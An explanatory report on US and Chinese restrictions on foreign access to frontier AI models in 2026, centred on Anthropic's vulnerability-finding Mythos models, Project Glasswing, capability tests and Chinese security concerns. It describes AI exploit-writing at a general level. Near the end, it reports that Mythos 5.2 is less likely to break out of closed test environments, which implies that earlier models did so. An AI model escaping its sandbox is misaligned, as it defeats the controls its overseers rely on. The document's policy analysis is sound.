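# US and Chinese restrictions on each other's access to advanced AI models

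## How states control access to AI models

In 2026 the United States and China both moved to restrict foreign access to their companies' most capable AI models, each mainly with the other in mind. The measures range from a US order addressed to one company to a Chinese draft list of technologies that would require an export licence. Both governments were responding to new models that find flaws in software and write working code to exploit them, above all the Mythos models of the American company Anthropic. The US government feared that foreign military intelligence would obtain such a model, while the Chinese government feared that someone would use one to attack Chinese networks.

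The main legal instrument is export control, which is much older than AI. It requires a seller to get permission before sending certain goods, software or know-how to foreign places or persons. Governments designed it largely for physical objects, such as machine tools and missile parts, which customs officers can hold at a port. A frontier model (one of the most capable models at a given time) is not a physical object that officers can hold, and foreigners can benefit from it without possessing it.

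Possessing an AI model mostly means having a file of numbers. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, describes how developers produce this file. The rule is a regulation from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. Developers first design an architecture, the arrangement of mathematical operations that turns an input into an output, and write it as code. The output is meaningless at first, so they train the model on large amounts of data, adjusting millions or billions of numerical parameters, called weights, until the output becomes useful. Many architectures are public, or a competent rival can reconstruct them, but the weights of an advanced model take thousands of specialised chips and several months to produce. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and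 alter the model, and can more easily remove its developer's safeguards.

### Five routes to a foreign user

Most foreigners who use frontier models reach them through an application programming interface (API) or a chatbot that works the same way. The customer sends a request over the internet, and the owner's computers run the model and return an answer, so the weights stay on those computers. This route leaves a state the most room to act after access has been granted, because the owner can close an account, block a country, refuse certain kinds of request or switch the model off. But nobody can take back the answers a customer already has. An exploit written by the model works until someone patches the flaw, and a large enough store of answers can be used to train a rival model, which engineers call distillation. The owner can also learn little from an account about the user's nationality.

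Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, has listed Meta, Google, Microsoft and the French company Mistral among those that have done so, though not always for their best models. A state can forbid future releases or order a website to remove the files, but it can't cut off access to copies already downloaded, which run without any contact with the developer. The US has so far not restricted these open-weight models. The voluntary pre-release reviews that the US government set up in 2026 also didn't cover them, although Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials told AI companies in August that they were considering including them.

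A company may also keep its weights secret but store a copy in a data centre abroad to serve customers there faster. The Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that American developers may need to do this. As long as the owner controls the machines, or at least the keys to them, it can delete the copy, and its government can order it to. But the copy could be stolen. The bureau judged that some risk remains even in an allied country with good export controls, and that after a single diversion further spread would be difficult to prevent, because copying weights takes only basic computer technology. The state would then have almost as little control over the weights as if the owner had published them, except that it may not know who has them.

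Engineers know training methods, which experiments failed, and how to make thousands of chips work together, and they pass this knowledge on in new jobs and in conversation. A government can require companies to get permission before sharing it with foreign colleagues, and an authoritarian government can stop engineers from travelling, but no government can make them forget what they know. However, this know-how goes out of date, and it is not enough to run a model. The bureau argued that a rival who knows a model's architecture still needs either the weights or the chips to train new ones. Much of American chip policy is based on that argument.

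Finally, a foreign buyer can acquire an AI company, along with its weights, code, staff and customer accounts. A government that opposes the deal does best to object before it closes. Afterwards it can order the buyer to return the shares, but it may not be able to recover the files or the knowledge that the two companies' engineers have shared.

Acting after the fact works well for API access, tolerably for a copy that the owner still controls, and badly for other forms of access. This is largely why US and Chinese law both rely on permission in advance.

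### The American tools

The basic statute is the Export Control Reform Act, which President Trump signed on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the act authorises the government to regulate exports, reexports (from one foreign country to another) and transfers within a foreign country. It also authorises a list of foreign persons and organisations that need special treatment on security grounds, which is the basis of the Entity List. The bureau can change these controls by final rule, without first publishing a proposal and taking comments, so it can tighten or loosen them quickly.

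The Export Administration Regulations sort goods, software and technology into numbered classes and set out when an exporter needs a licence for each class and destination. They also set how officials review applications for each class: with a presumption of approval, case by case, or with a presumption of denial, which falls just short of a ban.

If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee, US law treats this as an export, even though nothing has left the country. This is called a deemed export. American AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers, so a control on a model can restrict which of a laboratory's own employees have access to it.

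The other is the is-informed letter, in which Commerce tells one company that it needs a licence for exports it could previously make freely. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that Commerce has fairly regularly sent such letters to sellers of chips and chip-making equipment with customers in China, on the ground that the goods might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. Commerce does not publish the letters, and they often come before a public rule on the same subject. A letter can also be based on the risk that an item will reach a foreign military-intelligence service, a ground that the regulations limit to particular countries, including China and Russia. The letters let the government act quickly, but other companies and the public cannot read the reasons or tell who might be next.

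For years, export controls did not seem to cover API access. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that no export takes place when people use software over a network without receiving the code or the underlying technology. Industry relied on that view in building its cloud services. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill before Congress at the end of June 2026, would have given BIS power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power. The bill is some evidence of that, though Congress sometimes legislates only to settle a doubt. Without waiting for the bill, Commerce treated API access to a model as requiring a licence in a letter to Anthropic that June, an approach Mayer Brown calls novel.

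### Chips first, then weights

American controls on AI began with hardware. In October 2022 BIS required licences to send advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. It argued that the chips would help China's armed forces with weapons design, planning and autonomous systems, and its security services with mass surveillance. A year later BIS extended the controls to more countries and to companies with a Chinese parent, wherever they bought the chips. In December 2024 it added the high-speed memory that AI chips depend on. Each round responded to gaps in the previous one, and by early 2025 BIS was citing credible reports that Chinese companies had bought the chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries the controls didn't cover.

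In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the most ambitious of these efforts. The rule required a licence by default to export advanced chips to any country. It gave 18 allies and partners easy terms, set quotas for most other countries and kept the existing strict rules for China. It also contained what Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) describes as the first export controls on model weights.

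The control on weights covered closed models (those with unpublished weights) whose training had taken more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The bureau used the operation count as a proxy for ability because more computing tends to produce a better model, and because developers set the amount before training starts. It would refuse licence applications for most of the world by default. But companies based in the United States or the 18 partner countries could send weights to most destinations without a licence if they met security conditions. This exception excluded China and other arms-embargoed countries. The rule also covered models trained abroad using chips derived from American technology.

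The bureau exempted open-weight models from the control because it knew of none that had passed the threshold and judged that their benefits to researchers and small firms outweighed the risk for the time being. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open one, since no one would have much reason to steal it. It deliberately left API access unrestricted so that people around the world could use American models while the weights stayed in secure locations. Foreign staff at American laboratories did not need a deemed-export licence for the weights.

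Critics objected to the rule's threshold and its breadth. In Reason's *Trump Is Repeating Biden's AI Mistakes*, Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, pointed out that every model then in existence fell below the threshold, and that a lot of training does not in itself make a model intelligent or risky. The first was deliberate, because BIS was targeting the next generation of models. BIS had a weaker answer to the second point. It called the number of training operations a reasonable proxy and promised to consider better measures, but that number does not indicate whether a model is good at breaking into computers, the ability that alarmed both governments a year later. John Villasenor of the Brookings Institution objected to the limits on roughly 150 countries, which he thought would reduce demand for American chips.

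The new administration dropped the rule on 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply. Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) records that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply it, and that a formal notice and a replacement would follow. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the bureau deleted most of the text, including the entry for model weights, only on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that introduced licences for chips in data centres that serve Chinese companies. The control on weights therefore stayed in the regulations, unenforced, for eighteen months. Policy on chips also loosened during that time. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*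 (2026), published in January, moved some chip sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

### China's two regimes

China also controls technology exports, under two separate bodies of law. The older one relies on a catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad (prohibited) or may send only with permission (restricted). The Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology publish it jointly. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) is an English version by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. The July 2025 edition has 23 prohibited entries and 109 restricted ones, ranging from silkworm breeding and calligraphy paper making to rare-earth separation and satellite encryption. Officials may restrict a technology to protect national security, the public interest, public morality, health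 or the environment. Other laws and regulations, not the catalogue, set out how they judge applications.

Its legal authority comes from the Foreign Trade Law, according to Geopolitechs' commentary *Strengthening Legal Toolkit for International Economic Confrontation*. Legislators adopted the latest revision of that law on 27 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026 (Xinhua, *China adopts revised Foreign Trade Law*, 2025). The revision broadened the article that lets MOFCOM restrict or prohibit trade in particular goods and technologies, formerly Article 15 and now Article 18. It also added the protection of national sovereignty, security and development interests to the aims in the law's opening article, as the side-by-side text in Wei's *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)* (2025) shows.

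The other regime is the Export Control Law, in force since December 2020. It covers military items, nuclear items and dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications. It is closer to the American system, with licences, control lists and checks on the end user. Much like the American deemed-export rule, it also applies when a Chinese company or citizen provides a controlled item to a foreigner. The law allows China to take countermeasures against a country that abuses export controls in ways that harm China. CSET counts two dual-use lists in addition to the catalogue, so a Chinese exporter has to check three documents.

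The catalogue was the first of these controls to affect AI in a political dispute. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of the video app TikTok, to sell the app's American business. Two weeks later the two ministries revised the catalogue and added, among much else, technology for "personalized information push" services. This means recommendation algorithms, which learn a user's preferences from large amounts of data and match content to them. TikTok owed its value to its algorithm. The entry names no company, but its timing and the choice to restrict exports rather than prohibit them leave little doubt that it was aimed at the TikTok sale. A restriction gave Beijing a say in the terms without blocking every sale that included the algorithm.

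Another item from 2020, "information countermeasure technology", drew less notice. Its entry number begins with 20, for the year it joined the catalogue. The entry restricts the export of methods for discovering software vulnerabilities and for writing and injecting malicious code. On its face, the ability that made Mythos alarming had already been on China's restricted list for nearly six years, though the ministries are very unlikely to have had a language model in mind. The software section of the July 2025 edition covers Chinese speech recognition, machine translation and the automated grading of exam papers, but not general-purpose AI models. MOFCOM proposed adding them in a draft of October 2026.

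### When a model becomes strategic infrastructure

Analysts call a technology "strategic infrastructure" when a state claims the right to control its holders, users and inputs because the state's security and economy depend on them. There are three tests for whether a state treats a technology this way. The state decides who may use or hold the technology. It guards the inputs, which for AI are chips, computing capacity, skilled people and money. And it ties the technology to defence or to critical systems such as power grids, banks and telephone networks.

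Many ordinary dual-use goods would pass one of these tests, so the combination matters, as does enforcement. As written, the AI Diffusion Rule passed all three. In practice, at the end of 2025 the United States restricted access to chips for stated military reasons, while the companies selling American models mostly decided whether foreigners could use them. China could block the export of a recommendation algorithm, but its export-control list had no comparable entry for its leading general-purpose models, several of which anyone could download.

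The official texts use words other than "infrastructure". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), which announced the November 2026 rule, referred to "sensitive American technology". The earlier AI Diffusion Rule used the term "dual-use" for models, and the Chinese catalogue gives national security and the public interest as its grounds. This is mostly language used for dangerous goods that a state keeps out of the wrong hands, whereas "infrastructure" suggests something the country itself runs on. American law comes closest to that meaning in a passage of the 2018 Act, which makes leadership in "foundational technology that is essential to innovation" part of national security.

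## Claude Mythos Preview, a model kept to selected organisations

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new language model, Claude Mythos Preview, but said it did not plan to offer the model to the public. The company thought it was too good at breaking into software. Anthropic gave access to about fifty organisations, mostly companies and foundations behind widely used software, so they could fix their code before anyone else had a similar model. No law required Anthropic to restrict access, and the US government did not cut off access to a particular model until June.

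### Finding, exploiting and repairing flaws

Any large program contains mistakes, and a few of them let an outsider crash it, read its data or take control of the machine it runs on. Finding such a flaw mostly involves reading the code closely and testing suspicions against the running program. Writing an exploit, the code that uses the flaw, is a separate and often rarer skill. Programmers call a flaw a zero-day vulnerability if nobody who could fix it knows about it.

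Fixing a flaw takes longer and involves more people. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and report it privately to the software's maintainers, who write, test and publish a patch. Then every user has to install it. By convention, the finder keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch appears, to give users time to update.

Attackers and defenders both need to find flaws, and defenders also use working exploits to prove that a flaw is serious. Defenders must then patch every machine, because an attacker needs only one unpatched machine. A published patch can also help attackers. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* (2026), by Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, calls it a roadmap to the bug. Anthropic tested Mythos on flaws that Mozilla and Microsoft had made public in January and February. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws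 in hours* (2026) reports that the model produced its first demonstration exploit for the core of Windows within 31 minutes.

A better model helps whoever gets it first. Anthropic attributes Claude Mythos Preview's hacking abilities, which it did not set out to build, to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone. If that is right, any laboratory that trains a model to program well enough will end up with something similar.

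### What Anthropic measured

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic tested the model. Researchers put a program and its source code on a computer cut off from the internet, asked the model in a short paragraph to find a security flaw, and let it work on its own. They ran many copies at once, each starting from a different file, and used another copy to filter out trivial reports.

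In about a month, Mythos Preview found zero-day vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, which let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs that found it cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. Another flaw, in a video library called FFmpeg that nearly every large video service relies on, was 16 years old and in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Carlini and colleagues did not consider the FFmpeg flaw critical, because an attacker would struggle to do much with it.

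In tests, Mythos Preview was far better at exploiting software flaws than Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had found flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs web pages' scripts, and Mozilla then patched them all. When researchers asked Opus 4.6 to turn those flaws into working exploits, it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way another 29 times. Anthropic also regularly runs its models against about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst failure they can cause on a scale from one to five. Opus 4.6 reached level three once, while Mythos Preview reached level five, complete control over what the program does, on ten fully patched targets.

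Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one the next morning. The need for skill has always helped limit who can mount a serious attack. If this result holds generally, that limit is now weaker.

Outsiders could check little of this in April, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic would not describe them. It published cryptographic fingerprints of its reports so that anyone could later confirm that the reports existed. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called the programme a fantastic PR move, denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models, and objected that the company was asking people to trust it.

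Claude Mythos Preview's severity ratings have held up less well as more people have checked them. At launch, Anthropic's contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 open-source flaws that the model rated high or critical. They found that 91% were real but only 62% were that serious. In September, Patrick Garrity (2026) compared the model's ratings with those of the software's maintainers in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The model had rated 91.5% of the findings high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and maintainers may prefer a milder label for their own mistakes, but a gap of 40 percentage points is large.

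### Outside tests

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that has tested models' cyber skills since 2023. Some of its tests are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a practice system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level challenges, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also built a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

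No one was defending that network, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, but declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones. The model at first failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment, but the institute later recorded three complete runs in ten attempts.

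The fullest independent review is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. It combined about fifteen cybersecurity tests, most of them on exploit writing, into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which some people had thought equal to Mythos Preview, was about three months ahead. Epoch AI attributed the view that the two were equal partly to tests of an early, weaker version of Mythos Preview, and partly to tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

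Epoch AI was much less sure about the model's ability to find flaws. At 21 notable organisations, the number of publicly recorded high- and critical-severity flaws was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But those organisations were also searching harder, with up to $100 million of Anthropic's credits available, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, but recognising a known flaw is easier than finding it in a large body of code.

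Curl, a heavily audited program for transferring data, was a harder test because its maintainers had already used several other AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview produced five reports, only one of which identified a real flaw, and that flaw was of low severity. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more than the earlier tools had. Mozilla had better results, perhaps because Firefox had more flaws left to find. While testing Mythos Preview, it fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

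The jump in exploit writing matters most to the decision to restrict the model. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's ability to build complete attacks out of flaws as Anthropic's greatest worry and a main reason for the limited release. Epoch AI's review supports this and also suggests that the model's largest advance was in the skill attackers need most, although exploits help defenders discard false alarms.

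But some practitioners thought the official reaction was excessive. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, head of the security company Semgrep, accepted that the technical advance was real but saw little evidence yet of how it would carry over to actual attacks.

### How Project Glasswing worked

Anthropic called its access programme Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven launch partners, all American: the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia, Cisco and Broadcom, the security companies Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Partners could use the model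 to search their own systems and open-source code for flaws, and agreed to share what they learned as far as they could.

Partners used the model over the internet, through Anthropic's own service or those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and never had copies of its weights. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. After that, partners would pay $25 for every million tokens (pieces of words) they sent to the model and $125 for every million it produced, which was expensive. The company also gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

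Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that organisations left out of the first group spent two months lobbying to get in. On 2 June Anthropic admitted about 150 more. They came from more than 15 countries and from industries such as power, water and healthcare, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet the company's security requirements, and Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect over 100 million people. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency were among those with access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

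In August Anthropic began letting business customers have Mythos 5, the successor to Claude Mythos Preview, scan code they owned. Customers received a list of flaws and suggested patches, but no direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that this prevents them from steering the model towards an attack. The company also set aside $35 million in credits for open-source security.

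On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals and divided access into three tiers, described in Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. The lowest tier covers defensive work and is open to small hospitals and individual researchers. The middle tier adds authorised test attacks. The highest is for organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and existing Glasswing members moved into it. Anthropic reviews each applicant for the highest tier together with the US government, whereas in April it had chosen the participants itself.

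### Requests from China

In September 2025, before Mythos existed, Anthropic barred companies under Chinese ownership from its services, wherever they operated. A lawyer told AFP, in a report carried by RTÉ, that this was the first formal, public ban of its kind by a major US AI company, but expected it to have little immediate commercial effect. An Anthropic executive put the cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

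At least one Chinese request for Mythos seems to have followed. The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model* relays a New York Times report that a representative of a Chinese think tank asked Anthropic for access and that the company refused on the spot. The article is short and second-hand, and its figure for the number of institutions with access doesn't match Anthropic's. A request from a think tank is also not a government request, even if officials in Washington took it seriously.

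The refusal is plausible because it was existing policy. In June, a spokesperson repeated that Anthropic prohibits access to its products from within China, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). In the launch announcement, Anthropic had also listed China among the states behind cyberattacks and called for the US and its allies to keep a decisive lead in AI. Chinese organisations therefore had little reason to see the company as neutral in deciding who got access.

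### Do patches protect those left out?

The argument for restricted release is that it gives some defenders a head start. If Anthropic released the model to everyone at once, attackers could start writing exploits the same day, while defenders would need weeks or months to repair their systems. Anthropic expected other companies to build similar models soon, and believed that neither it nor anyone else had safeguards strong enough to stop misuse.

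Organisations outside Glasswing run the same software as those inside it. Linux, for example, runs most of the world's servers, including many in China. A Chinese bank left out of the programme can't use the model to check its systems, so it must wait for others to find and fix the flaws.

Anthropic's best reply is that repairs to shared software reach everyone. When the maintainers of Linux or FFmpeg publish a patch, a bank in Shanghai can install it as easily as one in New York. This holds for a product like Firefox, whose maker has its own engineers and sends updates directly to users. It doesn't apply to software that Chinese companies write for themselves, which no Glasswing partner has reason to examine. For open-source software maintained by volunteers, the benefit depends on how fast they can work, and so far they have been slow.

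Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) counted over 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity that the company and its partners had found. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked the company to send its reports more slowly. Anthropic said the 90 days had barely begun, but acknowledged that people could no longer repair flaws as fast as the model found them.

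By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had listed 37,966 possible flaws on its public dashboard. It had reported 5,087 of them, in 680 open-source projects, and maintainers had patched 629, or about one in eight. Many of the reports seem to have been recent, so that share will probably rise. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity found only 217 fixes marked in the detailed ledger that Anthropic publishes alongside the dashboard, a mismatch similar to one he had found in September. Even less is known about the partners' own software. Todd reports that partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, but the number comes from a survey of some of them, and fewer than half disclosed how many they had patched.

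Even the figure of 629 patched flaws overstates the protection, because Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once the maintainers publish a repair, and warns that users may not have installed it widely. The usual 45-day allowance is based on the assumption that many users will take weeks to do so. An attacker whose model can turn a published patch into an attack within hours, or in 31 minutes in that one case, has most of that time to use it. Hospitals and power companies often have to test a patch before installing it, so they are among the last to be protected.

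Patches therefore resolve only part of the objection. Anthropic and its contractors hold details of thousands of unrepaired flaws in software that Chinese organisations also use, and this did not ease the Chinese government's fear that American models would be used against China.

Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws the programme found. By November, VulnCheck had credited Anthropic with finding 442 publicly catalogued flaws and knew of attacks using only two of them. Garrity takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. I would be wary of concluding either way, because defenders found these flaws first, and the worry was about what attackers would find with a similar model of their own.

 

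### Comparable models since April

Anthropic's lead was brief, and it may never have had one in finding flaws. In May, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) cited outside tests suggesting that OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber matched Mythos at finding flaws and writing exploits. Epoch AI's later index put the standard GPT-5.5 clearly behind Mythos on exploits. OpenAI also vetted security researchers and organisations before giving them its less restricted models.

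On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected organisations and Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public. Fable 5 had filters that blocked security work useful to attackers as well as defenders. In April Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public entirely, whereas with Fable 5 it mainly withheld certain answers. Days after the June release, a US order cut foreigners off from both Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

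That makes the filters important, and Anthropic has published some evidence that they work. In October it tested its access tiers on CyScenarioBench, a set of long simulated attacks. According to Todd, the filters on the public version stopped every attempt at the first request, while a user in the middle tier could complete 34 of 50. Epoch AI lists success rates of 29% for Mythos Preview and 37% for Mythos 5 on a test of the same name. The conditions may have differed, but the comparison suggests that the underlying ability has grown since spring.

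The latest version, Mythos 5.2, came out in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that Anthropic found it better at discovering flaws and less likely to break out of closed test environments. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the company still limits access to vetted organisations, but prices start at $8 and $40 per million tokens, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost. In June the company had predicted that many other developers would have models of this class within six to twelve months, so as early as December 2026, and that some might release them without safeguards.

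## China's fear that US models will be used to attack it

On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, two American AI models, as a danger to the country's critical computer networks. Chen's ministry oversees intelligence work and the secret police. By then Chinese security companies, market analysts and unnamed officials had been raising similar worries for months. Organisations with access to Mythos could look for weak points in software that China runs, and China had no such model to look for them first.

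### What Chinese officials have said

Chen wrote under his own name in *China Cyberspace*, the journal of the country's internet regulator. *China's spy chief names two US AI models as a cyber threat* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chen listed six risks from AI and gave no example of an attack. He put political risk first, fearing that hostile forces would use AI to produce rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and in bulk. He put hacking second, arguing that some countries and organisations could now find large numbers of flaws, link them into a route of attack and carry out complicated break-ins automatically.

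Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, points out that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. He also did not mention China's own hacking. Chen's article was partly diplomacy, since he also complained about foreign export controls and closed-source AI and presented China as the open alternative. Xi Jinping was due to visit the United States eleven days later.

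In July, Reuters spoke to three anonymous sources familiar with meetings between China's Ministry of Commerce and large technology companies about limiting foreign access to Chinese models. Two said the authorities were deeply worried that Mythos could exploit software flaws and that Washington might use it against Chinese interests. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), which carried the report, adds that state media had publicly raised similar concerns but doesn't name an outlet.

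Bloomberg reported in August that officials in Beijing saw Mythos as a possible offensive weapon. They were drafting responses in case Washington acted first, including sanctions on American AI companies, according to The Next Web's *China champions open AI to the world*. Such sanctions would have little effect on Anthropic, because it does no business in China. The Standard's *China fears US uses AI models as weapons* relays from the same report that officials also asked why Anthropic refused China access to the model for normal purposes. That complaint is hard to square with their fear, since a government that regards a model as a weapon should expect a rival to withhold it. In October, China itself proposed a ban on exporting offensive cyber AI.

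Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg named an official, and their sources may overlap. But both reports fit what Chen published soon afterwards, so there is little reason to doubt the worry is real. It is harder to tell how much the worry influenced any particular decision.

Chinese researchers who speak on the record tend to be milder. Before the two presidents met in May, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University said China probably hoped Washington would distinguish governing AI from containing China's technology (Republic World, *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*). Sun has taken part in unofficial US–China talks on AI.

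### Zhou Hongyi and "one-way transparency"

The best-known public version of the argument comes from a speech that Zhou Hongyi gave at a conference in Beijing on 24 June. Zhou founded 360, a security company that sells to Chinese government bodies and businesses. Caijing's *周鸿祎：AI降维打击网络安全行业* (2026) gives the company's account of the speech, with a disclaimer that readers should verify it.

Zhou argued that attack and defence had stayed roughly in balance for thirty years because valuable flaws were rare and expensive to find. Only a few top experts and state teams could keep finding them. AI makes the search fast and cheap, so flaws that have gone unnoticed in old code for years will be found one after another.

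Zhou called the result a "second one-way transparency". In the first, foreign hacking groups hid inside Chinese networks for long periods and could see the defenders, who couldn't see them. 360 spent twenty years on that problem. Now the attackers can also work faster and run many AI hackers at once, while Chinese defenders still depend on a few experts working by hand. Zhou said Chinese systems look like a sieve to such an attacker. He expected frequent attacks on critical infrastructure and major industries over the next few years.

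Zhou drew two conclusions from this, and they don't fit together well. The first was that China should find and repair its own flaws before anyone else finds them. The second was that China must not leave Mythos in American hands alone. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reported that he called the model a "cyber nuclear weapon". The Decoder quotes him as saying that nuclear powers have avoided nuclear war because each could deter the other, and that the same is true of cybersecurity.

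The comparison is weak because a country can show its missiles and still have them, while a secret software flaw loses most of its value once the other side learns of it. Patching shared software also removes the flaw for both countries. If China finds and reports a Linux flaw that an American agency had been saving, the agency can no longer count on it. China can therefore use a tool like Mythos to become a good deal safer without threatening anyone. Zhou also had a commercial reason to call for a Chinese Mythos, because he launched one in the same speech.

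Analysts at the Chinese arm of IDC, a market research firm, had made a more careful argument in April, which appears in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, a collection of translated Chinese reactions. They warned that Chinese banks, power companies, hospitals and government offices would stay exposed to flaws in shared software for longer than members of Project Glasswing, because Chinese vendors would have to find and fix those flaws alone. Unlike Zhou's argument, this one holds even if no American agency attacks China, because criminals can use the same flaws.

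Some Chinese commentators saw the launch mainly as business. Founder Park, a publication for entrepreneurs, imagined Anthropic choosing whom to protect first by how much they paid and how far they shared its values, and likened this to a profitable protection racket. Cyber Zen Heart, an influential technology account, accepted that the safety concerns were genuine but thought that calling the model too strong to release also helped Anthropic charge high prices and control its customers.

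Few denied the model's abilities, and ChinaTalk describes the mood as grudging respect. A writer for the technology outlet GeekPark defended the decision to hold the model back, and an anonymous security researcher told another outlet, X.PIN, that it made sense to give large companies a head start. The researcher thought that the model lowered the skill needed for an attack, but that the published examples were still far from an attack that could empty someone's payment account.

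### Searching software that China runs

The fear of attack depends on three claims. The first is that American companies and agencies can search for flaws in the software that China runs. The second is that China has no equal tool for finding those flaws first. The third is that American agencies may keep the flaws they find for use in attacks instead of telling someone who could fix them. If all three are true, the United States could enter Chinese networks through flaws that nobody in China knows about.

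The claim about searching is plainly true of shared software. Anyone can download Linux's source code and test it without touching a computer in China. Software written by Chinese companies takes more work, because an agency would first have to obtain a copy and would often lack the source code, which Anthropic's researchers usually gave the model in their tests. But an intelligence agency, unlike most Glasswing partners, has a reason to make the effort.

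An attacker who has found a flaw in a program still needs to reach a machine that runs it and get past the machine's other defenses to break into a particular bank. The UK AI Security Institute's tests did not establish whether Mythos Preview could do this on a well-defended network.

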